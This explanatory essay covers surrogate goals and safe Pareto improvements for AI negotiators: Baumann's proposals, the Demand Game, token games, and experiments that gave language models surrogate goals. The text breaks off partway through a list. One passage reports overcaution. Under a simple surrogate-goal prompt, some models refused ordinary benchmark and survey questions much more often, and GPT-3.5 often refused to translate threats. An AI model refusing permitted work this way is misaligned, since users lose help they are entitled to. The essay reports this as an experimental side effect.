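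A surrogate goal also requires less judgement about the other side. Bob might offer Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that he would have to base it on how she would otherwise have behaved. Yudkowsky's refusal rule requires the agent to estimate both the fair share and the counterpart's alternatives. With a surrogate goal, the agent only has to respond as it would have anyway, whether or not Alice's demand is reasonable. This advantage disappears if Bob lets his agent bargain harder because he knows a failed negotiation will hurt him less.

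### Choosing a surrogate

In Baumann's original example, an agent that wants money but wants to survive even more adopts a deliberately strange goal: preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere instead.

The sphere is so specific because the surrogate goal should not interfere with anything else the agent does. Platinum spheres of this size practically never occur, so the agent can ignore them until someone makes a threat. Baumann would prefer a dormant goal, which becomes active only when someone makes a threat. The agent would then object to a sphere made to extort it, but not to one that existed for another reason. This requires the agent to distinguish threats from offers of mutually beneficial trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

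The surrogate goal should also be separate from the original one. If the agent wanted to survive and adopted the surrogate goal of preventing murder, a single death threat would target both. Even with separate goals, an extortionist might threaten both to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as preventing the creation of a sphere, which the agent considers worse the larger it is. An extortionist could then increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead of also threatening the agent's life.

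Ideally, the change should make the agent neither more nor less attractive to threaten, which Baumann calls threatener-neutrality. This is hard to maintain because costs change. A new mining technology might make platinum cheap, or other industries might use up the supply. The law may also treat the two threats differently, since death threats are illegal but threats to make platinum spheres presumably are not. Baumann therefore suggests a rule that picks a different surrogate for each set of circumstances, so that the surrogate is always about as easy to threaten as the original goal. Burning money partly solves this problem because the threatener can burn exactly what the default threat would have cost.

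If several agents adopt surrogate goals, they also need to coordinate their choices. A threat to kill someone puts pressure on her whole family. If each relative has chosen a different surrogate, a surrogate threat pressures only one of them, so the extortionist may prefer the original threat. But if people whose interests only partly overlap all share a surrogate, the others may lose resources because of a threat meant for one of them. Baumann proposes assigning surrogates so that similar original goals get similar surrogates and different goals get different ones. He admits it is unclear how agents would agree on such a scheme, and that some might gain by departing from it.

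Yudkowsky also objected that once the agent truly cares about platinum spheres, it has the same reason to protect this goal as it had to protect its life, so it may adopt another surrogate goal to protect the first. It may also want to delete the surrogate goal to avoid threats against it. He concluded that the idea fails. Baumann replied that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals, for example by valuing them for their own sake, though he was not sure how to implement this. An updateless agent avoids the problem because it can follow a policy of taking surrogate threats seriously without changing what it values.

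Baumann also considers choosing a surrogate goal that the principal would like to see violated. If Bob's agent dreaded donations to Bob's favourite charity, an extortionist who carried out a threat to make one would be helping Bob. Baumann calls this version "particularly brittle". One problem is that the agent would have to avoid opposing such donations in ordinary life.

### Baumann's four obstacles

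In a later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann lists four obstacles: private information, a conflict between credibility and non-interference, inference about whole populations, and the side effects of threats.

Private information makes it hard to know which target a threatener will prefer. Alice may know that regulators would never punish her for attack adverts, while Bob thinks they probably would. Bob then chooses a surrogate that he thinks is the easier target, but Alice still prefers the adverts. He can allow for such surprises by making the surrogate threat more attractive, but this improves Alice's bargaining position.

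Baumann's 2019 model quantifies this trade-off by using the Nash bargaining solution to estimate how much the target concedes. If carrying out a fully credible threat costs the target T and the threatener C, the target concedes (T − C)/2. In the running example, Bob would concede $450, half the difference between $1,000 and $100. If the threat cost Alice only $80 to carry out, he would concede $460, so each dollar he takes off her cost adds 50 cents to his concession.

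In Baumann's numerical example, the threatener's private payoff from carrying out each threat is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate threat is more attractive than the default threat by an average of μ. The first three columns below follow from his formulas. The last two show the expected benefit minus the bargaining loss for two levels of the expected harm p × T.

| μ | Share of threats aimed at the surrogate | Bargaining loss | Net benefit if expected harm is 1 | Net benefit if expected harm is 10 |
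|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | −0.10 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | −0.52 | 8.3 |

If the threats are fairly mild, a target loses more by trying to deflect most of them than it saves. If the expected harm is ten times as large, deflecting nearly all of them is worthwhile. Surrogate goals therefore suit rare disasters better than ordinary commercial pressure. Baumann concludes that, with private information, a target cannot both keep its bargaining loss very small and be confident of deflecting threats.

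A threatener may also be unsure how well a surrogate threat would work, even if neither side is hiding anything. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, shows that the surrogate may then have to be clearly more vulnerable than the original goal. Without this uncertainty, a slight difference would be enough. Suppose Alice is certain that the original goal's vulnerability score is 100, but thinks the surrogate's is equally likely to be 40 or 180, an average of 110. If she dislikes risk and values each score at its square root, the original goal is worth 10 to her and the surrogate about 9.9, so she threatens the original goal. Bob would have to raise the surrogate's higher score to about 187 for her to threaten the surrogate instead.

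Baumann gives an example of a threatener who mainly worries about targets with almost no vulnerability and values a score x at 1 − 1/x. For this threatener, no increase in the higher score could make up for the chance of a 40. A threatener who likes risk would prefer the uncertain surrogate. Baumann says it is unclear whether real threateners' preferences create such a severe trade-off.

Credibility conflicts with non-interference because people infer what others value from their actions. Someone who keeps taking steps to avoid death evidently wants to live. An agent with a well-designed surrogate goal does not ordinarily act on it, so its behaviour gives a threatener no evidence that the goal exists. The agent could spend some resources on the surrogate goal to make it believable, but its principal would lose those resources. Baumann hopes that developers will be able to build AI systems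 whose goals others can inspect.

The agent also has a reason to keep its new goal secret, since people who don't know about it can't threaten it. Baumann's 2017 post therefore recommends announcing the change before making it, or giving an AI system the surrogate goal from the start. If a threatener wrongly thinks the surrogate goal is fake, it will threaten the original goal and the agent will respond as it always has, leaving the agent no worse off than without a surrogate goal.

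Threateners also often rely on what they know about a population. In a fight, people punch each other in the face because everyone dislikes it. If you claimed to mind a light tap on the chest even more, your opponent would not believe you. Similarly, a threatener that assumes all AI negotiators care only about their principals' interests may not check whether a particular negotiator has a surrogate goal. A large part of the population might have to adopt a surrogate goal before anyone responded to it. Baumann thinks this may help explain why surrogate goals are rare among people.

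The last obstacle is that carrying out a threat can have effects besides the harm itself. A punch, unlike a tap on the chest, may knock you out and stop you from fighting back. Alice's adverts might likewise take so many of Bob's customers that he could no longer afford to compete with her. If she wants that, burning her own money is a poor substitute, even if Bob's agent fears both threats equally. Baumann thinks it would be very hard for a surrogate to reproduce such effects convincingly.

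### Four ways to give a language model a surrogate goal

In the first experiments on surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to a threat to burn money as they would to the corresponding default threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and usually corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its business directory. The default threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount.

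The models first needed a sensible way to respond to ordinary threats. In early trials, some tended never to give in, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to maximise expected utility for the user, always give in to highly effective threats, and never give in to harmless or empty ones.

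They then compared four methods:

- In simple prompting, the model received an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to treat the burning of money like harmful spending of the same amount, and labelled examples of surrogate threats, other threats and situations without threats.
- In three-step scaffolding, ordinary software called the model up to three times in separate conversations, to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding default threat, and respond to the translated version.
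- In three-step scaffolding with fine-tuned translation, the researchers also trained a model specifically for the translation step.
- In fine-tuning, they trained GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats as it would to the matching default threats.

In one of the translation examples, an author threatens to burn $500,000 unless a publisher increases the promotion budget for her books by $300,000. In the translated version, the author threatens to leave the publisher, which would also cost her $500,000. The model that answers sees only this version, so it can't know that the original threat was harmless to the user. If the first two steps worked perfectly, the model would be equally likely to give in to either threat. A single conversation can't guarantee this, because a model that knows nobody will get hurt may be less willing to give in.

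The researchers fine-tuned on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. They tried several sources of training answers. In the most direct version, they trained GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats with the same answers it had given to the matching default threats. This worked surprisingly well, even though the answers never mentioned surrogate goals. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

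### Measuring whether the responses match

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and recorded how often the model gave in. They compared the rate for surrogate threats after the intervention with the original rate for default threats, squared the difference, and averaged the result over all scenarios. If a model originally gave in to a default threat 40 per cent of the time and gave in to the surrogate threat 50 per cent of the time after the intervention, the squared difference would be 0.01.

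Random variation would make even a perfect method look flawed. If a model had a 50% chance of giving in to each threat, the rates in two sets of 20 responses would still have an average squared difference of 0.025. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of the variation due to chance. The result can be negative when the observed difference is smaller than chance alone would be expected to produce. A true value of 0.001 would mean a difference of about 3 percentage points.

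The researchers also checked for side effects. The model should respond to default threats as before, and should not become more likely to give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. It should also not try to save banknotes when nobody is making a threat, for example by campaigning against an art installation that burns them. They tested this with 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn by accident or on purpose, but nobody was making a threat.

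### What worked

Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely, with three-step scaffolding a close second and simple prompting much worse. This ranking was the same for all the models tested. Fine-tuning and scaffolding also left responses to default threats essentially unchanged, while simple prompting did not.

| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Typical change in behaviour when there was no threat |
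|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse | A little over 5 percentage points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 percentage points |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |

The percentages are rough because the researchers took square roots of their estimates to get them. When models answered without first writing out their reasoning, simple prompting changed their behaviour by more than 10 percentage points, a change the researchers thought would be unacceptable in most circumstances. The fine-tuned models also received the simple prompt in this test, so training alone may not explain their 9-point change.

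Scaffolding had the fewest side effects because the model answers normally if the first step finds no surrogate threat. It also performed well on pointless threats for every model. Fine-tuning generally did too, but the results for simple prompting varied between models.

Scaffolding and fine-tuning had little or no effect on performance on standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Simple prompting made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of these tests, apparently mostly because it refused to answer more often. It had no such effect on GPT-4, a similarly capable model, but GPT-4 refused far more often under simple prompting when asked whether it agreed with various statements about values and personality. A general instruction to adopt a surrogate goal can therefore disrupt work unrelated to threats, and the disruption is hard to predict from a model's ability.

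On this evidence, a developer who wanted to try a surrogate goal should start with scaffolding. It came close to fine-tuning on the main measure, had fewer side effects, and does not require access to the model's training. It also keeps the rule in ordinary software that an auditor can read, although the developer could remove the rule as easily as they added it. Scaffolding gives the model a policy for responding to threats without changing its goals, but DiGiovanni's account of concession equivalence requires only such a policy.

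### Limits of the evidence

The experiments used models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, and the fine-tuning was done in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. Nobody seems to have published a replication with newer models. Better models might detect and translate threats more reliably, and might need only a simple prompt to do so. But they might also be quicker to notice that a surrogate threat doesn't harm the user, and refuse to take it seriously.

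Some of the results are less reliable because GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats. With the three-step method, it gave usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Those 55 may not be representative, since a model is probably more likely to refuse when a threat is violent or illegal. The researchers greyed out these results in their charts.

The task was also much simpler than a real negotiation. The models could only give in or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious default threat to match. In reality, Bob might respond to the attack adverts with a positive campaign of his own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A default threat might also draw in a third party with no reason to care about a surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues recognise these problems and suggest that future tests measure how much other agents can extract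 with each kind of threat.

The scenarios supplied the surrogate threats and no one played Alice, so the experiments did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. In the worked example, Bob saves $100 per threat only if Alice switches targets, and a 6 per cent doubt about his agent is enough to stop her from switching to a cheaper threat. Testing this would require a second agent that could choose between the two threats, given varying amounts of evidence about how Bob's agent would respond.

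## Safe Pareto improvements: bargaining as before with less at stake

A surrogate goal makes a failed negotiation less harmful without changing how hard either side bargains. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) generalizes this idea. In another example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems bargain as they otherwise would, but promise that if talks fail, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting. He also mentions an old precedent, single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

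The parties must go on bargaining as before, because softening a clash can leave both sides worse off if it changes how they bargain. In the game of Chicken from the first section, a side that insists while the other yields gets 60 units to the other's 40, and a clash leaves both with nothing. Suppose a reform softens the clash, so that each side keeps 20 units. Insisting is now less risky, and a side gains by insisting whenever it thinks the chance that the other will insist is below one third, rather than one fifth. In the equilibrium where both sides randomise, clashes become almost three times as common (1 in 9 instead of 1 in 25), and each side's average payoff falls from 48 units to about 46.7.

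### The definition

Let p be the pair of policies two parties would use to bargain, where each policy may depend on the other, and let P be the set of pairs they might use. DiGiovanni defines an SPI as a transformation f that replaces each p with a new pair f(p), such that for every p in P, each party's payoff is at least as high under f(p) as under p. The payoffs under f(p) then weakly Pareto-dominate those under p, where "weakly" allows for cases in which neither payoff changes.

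An SPI differs from an ordinary compromise because it must hold "for every p". Tossing a coin to decide who yields in Chicken is better for both sides than a clash. But a side that would otherwise have got 60 because the other yielded expects only 50 from the coin, so it has no reason to agree. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that asking the parties what they expect would not help, because each gains by claiming that the other was going to yield.

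One could instead estimate how the parties would have bargained and look for something better on average. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) doubt that anyone can do this reliably, because they think there may never be a general answer to which of several equilibria players will choose. In their example, someone chooses a game for Alice and Bob. Whether Chicken is better for them than a guaranteed $5 each depends on how they would play Chicken. But suppose the choice is between two versions of Chicken, and the second replaces every payoff x in the first with 2x + 4. If no payoff in the first is below −4, the second is at least as good for both players, provided they play the two versions the same way.

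An SPI also avoids the dispute about fairness. If one negotiator follows the Nash norm and the other Kalai-Smorodinsky, a fair division requires at least one of them to give way. An SPI leaves both demands unchanged and changes only what happens if they are incompatible. According to DiGiovanni, this protects against side effects of other remedies, which could make conflict more likely by raising demands or make a party easier to exploit by lowering them. The protection is incomplete, because parties who expect an SPI to make conflict less harmful may choose tougher demands.

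### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced SPIs with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

| | Bobbesia: army, demands | Bobbesia: army, refrains | Bobbesia: no army, demands | Bobbesia: no army, refrains |
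|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: army, demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: army, refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: no army, demands** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: no army, refrains** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments leave the decision to representatives, Alice and Bob, whose judgement they trust more than their own. By default, each parliament tells its representative to do as well as possible for the country. The instructions are public and binding, but the parliaments cannot predict what the representatives will do.

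They can predict that both will raise an army, because an armed country does better than an unarmed one whatever the other does. Game theorists call having no army strictly dominated. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such actions would not change how they play. Deleting them here leaves the four cells at the top left, where war breaks out if both countries make demands.

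Now suppose the parliaments give new instructions. Neither representative may raise an army, and both must treat the outcome in which both demand the desert as if it were worth −3, although without armies it is really worth 1 to each country. Alice and Bob then face this game:

| | Bob demands | Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

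These numbers match the top-left corner of the original table. Two games are isomorphic if one can pair up their actions so that each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of those in the other, plus a constant. Here the multiple is 1 and the constant is 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer's other main assumption is that representatives play isomorphic games the same way once the dominated actions are removed. If Alice would have demanded the desert with an army, she now demands it without one, and the same goes for Bob.

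Under the new instructions, if either representative would have yielded, the countries get what they would have got anyway. If both would have gone to war, they get 1 each instead of −3. The average gain depends on how often war would have occurred, which the parliaments don't need to know. In the equilibrium where each representative makes a demand a quarter of the time, war would have occurred one time in 16, so the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the representatives were stubborn enough to fight half the time, each country would gain 2 on average.

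The SPI needs the false valuation of −3. If the countries had only banned armies and left the representatives' goals unchanged, demanding the desert would have been the better choice whatever the other side did. Both representatives would have demanded it, and each country would have received 1. A country that expected the other to back down, and so expected to get 2, would have rejected this plan, whereas under the SPI it still gets 2.

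Neither country can safely adopt the new instructions alone, because an armed opponent would overrun it. Each therefore tells its negotiator to play the new game if the other side's instructions are analogous, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can form an equilibrium for any SPI, provided that the default gives each side at least what it could secure against an opponent determined to harm it.

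### When only one side changes its instructions

A developer may be able to bind only its own negotiator. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that some games have a unilateral safe Pareto improvement, which requires only one side to change its instructions. In their example, two players each deploy a robot. Each robot chooses one of two projects, and the robots work better on the same one, but the players prefer different projects. Robot 2 manages a resource that both robots need. By default, robot 1 tries to steal it, so robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both down.

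Player 1 forbids its robot to steal. It also tells the robot to value each honest outcome as it valued the matching outcome with theft. Robot 2 sees these instructions and has no further reason to guard the resource:

| Projects chosen | With theft and guarding | With honest use and free access |
|---|---|---|
| Both on project 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Robot 1 on project 1, robot 2 on project 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
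| Robot 1 on project 2, robot 2 on project 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Both on project 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Both players do better in every row. Each of player 2's payoffs has risen by 1, so its robot faces the same choice as before, and robot 1 acts on its old valuations. If the robots play isomorphic games the same way, they choose the same projects as they would have by default.

A player with this much power to commit could apparently do better by ordering its robot to work honestly on project 2, which would give player 1 its best result of 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other player may already be committed to resisting this. Many people can't make elaborate commitments but will reliably punish someone who takes advantage of them, out of a sense of fairness or a desire for revenge. Others may want a reputation for resisting coercion. Neither motive gives them a reason to resist a change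 that leaves them better off.

### Token games

Giving a representative new goals is useful only if the other side can tell that the representative has them. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for SPIs based on promises that an outsider can check afterwards from the parties' actions. A court can enforce such promises, and a party that breaks them loses its reputation. Such promises also work for people who bargain for themselves, whose goals nobody can inspect.

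Their main device is the token game. Each party writes down a move, then both reveal their moves at the same time. On their own, these moves are cheap talk, meaning messages that don't affect payoffs and bind nobody. But the parties have promised in advance which real actions they will take after each pair of moves, and those promises give the token game its payoffs.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper illustrates this with a game called Chicken with Concede. Both players can dare or swerve, and player 2 can also concede:

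| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Swerving is always better for player 2 than conceding, so by default player 2 never concedes. This is a pity, because conceding produces the largest total, 8. The token game makes use of that total by having player 1 pay player 2 for conceding:

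| Written moves, player 1 first | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and receives 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and receives 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and receives 4 |

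Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, which turns −9 into −2, 1 into 3 and 3 into 4, and leaves 5 unchanged. No payoff falls, so the token game is an SPI if the players write down the moves they would otherwise have made.

They might because the token game halves both the gain and the loss from daring. In the original game, a player who dares instead of swerving gains 2 units if the opponent swerves (5 instead of 3) and loses 10 if the opponent dares (−9 instead of 1). In the token game, the player gains 1 or loses 5. In either game, then, a player should dare only if the chance that the other will dare is below one sixth. The change to the 60-unit game went wrong because it made the clash milder and left everything else the same, which shifted this threshold.

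It also explains why the players agree to a lottery that still makes them crash five times in twelve after they both write "dare". If they promised themselves (4, 4) in that case, both would always write "dare", and a player who had expected to win 5 would get only 4. An SPI based on isomorphism often has to keep some of the harm to preserve the incentives.

In the earlier paper, two countries dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. Lotteries over their possible claims turn each payoff v into 0.6v + 2, without any payments between the countries. The paper's table lists the new payoff for a naval clash as −5.5, but the formula gives −4, which the countries could obtain with an even lottery between a naval clash and joint control.

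Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study two other kinds of promise. In disarmament, the parties rule out certain actions. In a default-conditional commitment, they credibly reveal what they would have done and promise a better outcome instead. If all parties can make default-conditional commitments, an SPI exists whenever at least one outcome that remains after removing dominated actions is inefficient. These commitments may suit AI systems whose code a counterpart can inspect.

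### Burning money, side payments and outside bets

Ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, has no SPI based on a plain token game. For each player, an isomorphism turns every payoff v into mv + b, with m above zero. An SPI can't change the payoffs of an efficient outcome, because raising one player's payoff would lower the other's. In Chicken, (5, 1) and (1, 5) are both efficient, so the formula must leave 5 and 1 unchanged for each player. This requires m = 1 and b = 0, which leaves every other payoff unchanged as well.

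Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend token games in three ways to get around such obstacles. The simplest is to let players promise to destroy some of their own payoff, for example by burning money. This can produce the payoffs the formula requires when no available outcome does. In one example, the formula requires the outcome (4, 0) to become (5, 0), but any available way of giving player 1 more also gives player 2 more. The players therefore choose an outcome worth 5 to each, and player 2 burns its 5.

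With money burning, a two-player game has an SPI of this kind in two cases. In the first, no outcome that survives the removal of dominated actions is efficient in the full game. In the second, exactly one surviving pair of payoffs is efficient, and it gives some player the highest payoff they could get by default, when they could also have received less. Burning adds limited power, because if a game has no SPI without it, burning can help only one of the players.

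Side payments allow much more because they let the players divide the total from any outcome however they like. Any pair of token payoffs is then possible if its sum doesn't exceed the largest total in the game. Suppose we change ordinary Chicken only so that player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while player 2 swerves. The game then has an SPI even though neither player has a dominated action. Under the SPI, player 1's payoffs of −9, 1 and 3 rise to −6, 2 and 3.6, and player 2's stay the same.

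An SPI with payments always exists if every default outcome gives the players less than the largest possible total payoff. If some default outcomes reach that total, an SPI requires at least one player to get the same payoff in all of them. That payoff must be the player's best or worst, and the player must have some other payoff that can improve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players can transfer payoffs without loss or limit. Companies bargaining over money come close to meeting this assumption, but states bargaining over security may not.

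In ordinary Chicken, even payments between the players fail, because every outcome except the crash already has the largest total, 6. The remaining method brings in an outside bettor. The players promise that, whatever they write down, they will actually play an outcome with a total of 6, then make payments so that each ends up with its default payoff. If both write down Dare, each must end up with −9, so together they owe the bettor 24. Before they play, they sell the bettor the right to receive this money and split the price equally.

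If each player dares one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit, to a buyer who knows this. The players' combined average payoff rises from 5⅓ to 6, the most the game allows. Each player's payoffs all rise by the same amount, so their incentives are unchanged. The arrangement is insurance in reverse, because the players receive a fixed sum in advance and pay out if things go badly. It works for almost any game in which the players' combined payoff can vary. The buyer is making an ordinary bet and may lose money.

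The buyer profits when negotiators clash, so it must have no way to provoke a clash. The players must not commit to any strategy before the sale, since they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. They must not learn the price until they have played, since they might infer from it what the buyer expects them to do. Two separate pairs of players could exchange these rights with each other instead of selling them.

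### How often these improvements exist

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions, or 350,000 in total. They drew each payoff independently between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After removing dominated actions, they calculated whether each method could produce an SPI. They did not include outside bettors.

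| Method | An SPI exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain and have the same favourite | Both can gain but have different favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement | 7.5% | 0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| One fixed agreement, with payments | 10.1% | 0% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| New goals for representatives | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| New goals, with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| Plain token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
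| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

A fixed agreement is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) only if it is at least as good for both players as every outcome that might have occurred by default. The Demand Game uses the "new goals for representatives" method.

Token games with payments look far better than the other methods, and they also produced the largest average gain in total payoff, 0.15 compared with about 0.05 for each of the others. But in 71 per cent of the games where they worked, only one player could gain anything. The other player would lose nothing by agreeing, but would have no reason of its own to agree. Both players could gain in 13.3 per cent of all games, only slightly more than the 12.1 per cent for new goals with payments. The additional SPIs from money burning also benefited only one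 player.

The frequencies depend on the assumptions made about the players. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld also removed any action that is worse than some lottery over other actions, the figure rose from 9.0 to 13.5 per cent for plain token games and from 46.3 to 51.6 per cent for token games with payments.

Random games are also a poor guide to how often real negotiators could find an SPI. Most of these methods rely on dominated actions, which large random games seldom have. Real disputes often have an option like coming to the desert without an army, which neither side would risk alone but would make a clash much less harmful if both chose it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the methods compare than of how useful any of them would be.

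### The SPI selection problem

When a game has several SPIs, the parties may disagree about which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer named this the SPI selection problem. In Chicken with Concede, the players could add 2 to each of player 1's default payoffs and leave player 2's unchanged. The largest total would then be 8, which is feasible. They could also add 2 to each of player 2's payoffs instead, or add 1 to both players' payoffs. All three are SPIs, but the players rank them in opposite order. If each insists on its favourite and they adopt none, they play the original game, where they may crash.

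Payments make such disputes more common because they let the players shift gains from one to the other. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiment, the players had different favourites in 39 per cent of the games in which both could gain when they used plain token games, and in 63 per cent when payments were added. For new goals, the figure was 3 per cent without payments and 61 per cent with them.

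The disputes were also sharper. When the players had different favourites and one of them got its way, the other received a small part of the most it could have gained:

| Method | Share of its best gain a player gets from the other's favourite SPI | Share of its best gain a player gets from the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| New goals | 46% | 82% |
| New goals, with payments | 7% | 54% |
| Plain token game | 15% | 68% |
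| Token game with payments | 9% | 62% |

These figures assume that both players know what each SPI is worth to the other, and that every default outcome is equally likely. In practice, a player's valuation depends on how it thinks the original game would have gone, and it may have reasons to misrepresent this. If an SPI makes clashes less harmful, a player that expects to win by default will value it much less than one that expects a clash.

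A dispute over which SPI to use can still be less serious than the original dispute. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia could replace war with any of the peaceful outcomes (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). They would disagree about which to use, but whenever war would have broken out, each country would gain between 3 and 5 from any of them. Both would therefore lose more by adopting no SPI than by accepting the other's choice. In the Chicken example, by contrast, a player that gives way completely gains nothing. DiGiovanni reports that some forms of renegotiation, in which parties look for a better outcome after their demands prove incompatible, solve part of the problem.

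### Whether AI negotiators would play isomorphic games alike

Most of these results depend on the assumption that players treat isomorphic games alike. Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves raise the objection that people often coordinate using names, habits or other details that don't appear in the payoffs. Schelling called the outcomes that such details make prominent "focal points". If Alice regards sending an army as shameful but sending a diplomat as normal, she may make demands in the new game that she would never have made in the original one. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a full description of the game should include any details that matter. Their assumption then covers only games whose details also correspond, so it applies to fewer real cases.

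Language models give some reason to doubt this assumption. In the surrogate-goal experiments, models guided only by a prompt responded to how a threat was described as well as to what was at stake. The translation step that worked better there could also be used here, to convert a new game back into the original before the model receives it. Whether the assumption holds would then depend on the software, which a counterpart can audit more easily than a model's reasoning.

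A less obvious problem is that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may dare on one occasion and swerve on the next. In Chicken with Concede, player 1 might have won 5 in the default game but end up with −2 in the token game because player 2's random choice came out differently. If the probabilities are the same in both games, each player still does at least as well on average. But they are guaranteed to do at least as well in each individual outcome only if the negotiators use the same random draws in both games.

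The assumption about dominated actions may be harder to defend for AI systems. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that it becomes implausible if representatives can make further commitments, delegate again, or play repeatedly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, cooperation is dominated, but two systems that can make conditional promises may both choose it. A principal that relies on this assumption would therefore have to stop its negotiator from making new commitments, and show the other side that it had done so.

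The parties also need to know the payoffs. If player 1's real payoff from a crash is −30, a token game built on a payoff of −9 gives player 1 different incentives from the original game. Parties with private information therefore can't be sure that a proposed game is isomorphic to the one they are in.

### The justification gap

Even if players do treat isomorphic games alike, an SPI is only guaranteed to be better than the default, and a principal may have a better option than the SPI. Oesterheld pointed out this "justification gap", and DiGiovanni restates it in the terms of the definition above. In the Demand Game, the SPI improves on every way the representatives might play the true game, all of which are in P. But for some of these ways of playing, a third set of instructions might serve one of the countries better than either the true game or the SPI.

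Suppose Aliceland considers telling Alice to treat a clash without armies as worth −1 instead of −3. Alice would then have less to fear from a clash and might make more demands. If Bob responded by yielding more often, Aliceland would gain. If he didn't, Aliceland would lose little from the extra clashes, because each is really worth 1. The SPI's advantage over the default gives Aliceland no reason to reject this plan. Bobbesia could refuse to take part unless Alice's instructions assign the full −3, but then the case for the SPI depends on Bobbesia's response as well as on the comparison with the default.

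The default may also shift. Oesterheld describes someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI system in 20 years and knows that it will have a surrogate goal. If this person makes many other decisions differently in the meantime because threats frighten them less, the surrogate goal is no longer an improvement on what they would otherwise have done. He suggests adopting the surrogate goal first and deciding on other commitments afterwards, so that whoever sets the demands still has something to lose.

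Another way to close the gap is to enlarge P. DiGiovanni and colleagues define an SPI as a transformation of whole programs, which can contain any conditional commitments. A transformation that improves on every pair of programs also improves on the pair in which Alice has the bolder instructions. Aliceland can then choose whatever policy it thinks best, apply the transformation to it, and do at least as well as before, provided that Bobbesia also applies the transformation and doesn't change its own policy in response.

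## When each party would agree to a safe Pareto improvement

An SPI leaves every party at least as well off, but only if all of them adopt it. Each party decides for itself whether joining is better than staying out. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 units. Giving it up is worth 0, and war would leave each side with −50. Without any promise from A, B would accept 30 units to avoid a war, leaving A with 70. Now suppose A promises to settle any clash by a random draw for the whole territory, with equal odds, so that a clash is worth an average of 50 to each side instead of −50. B can then demand all 100 units, because if A refuses, B still gets a draw worth 50 on average. A now expects 50 at most.

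DiGiovanni lists three reasons why a party might decline an SPI that would benefit everyone:

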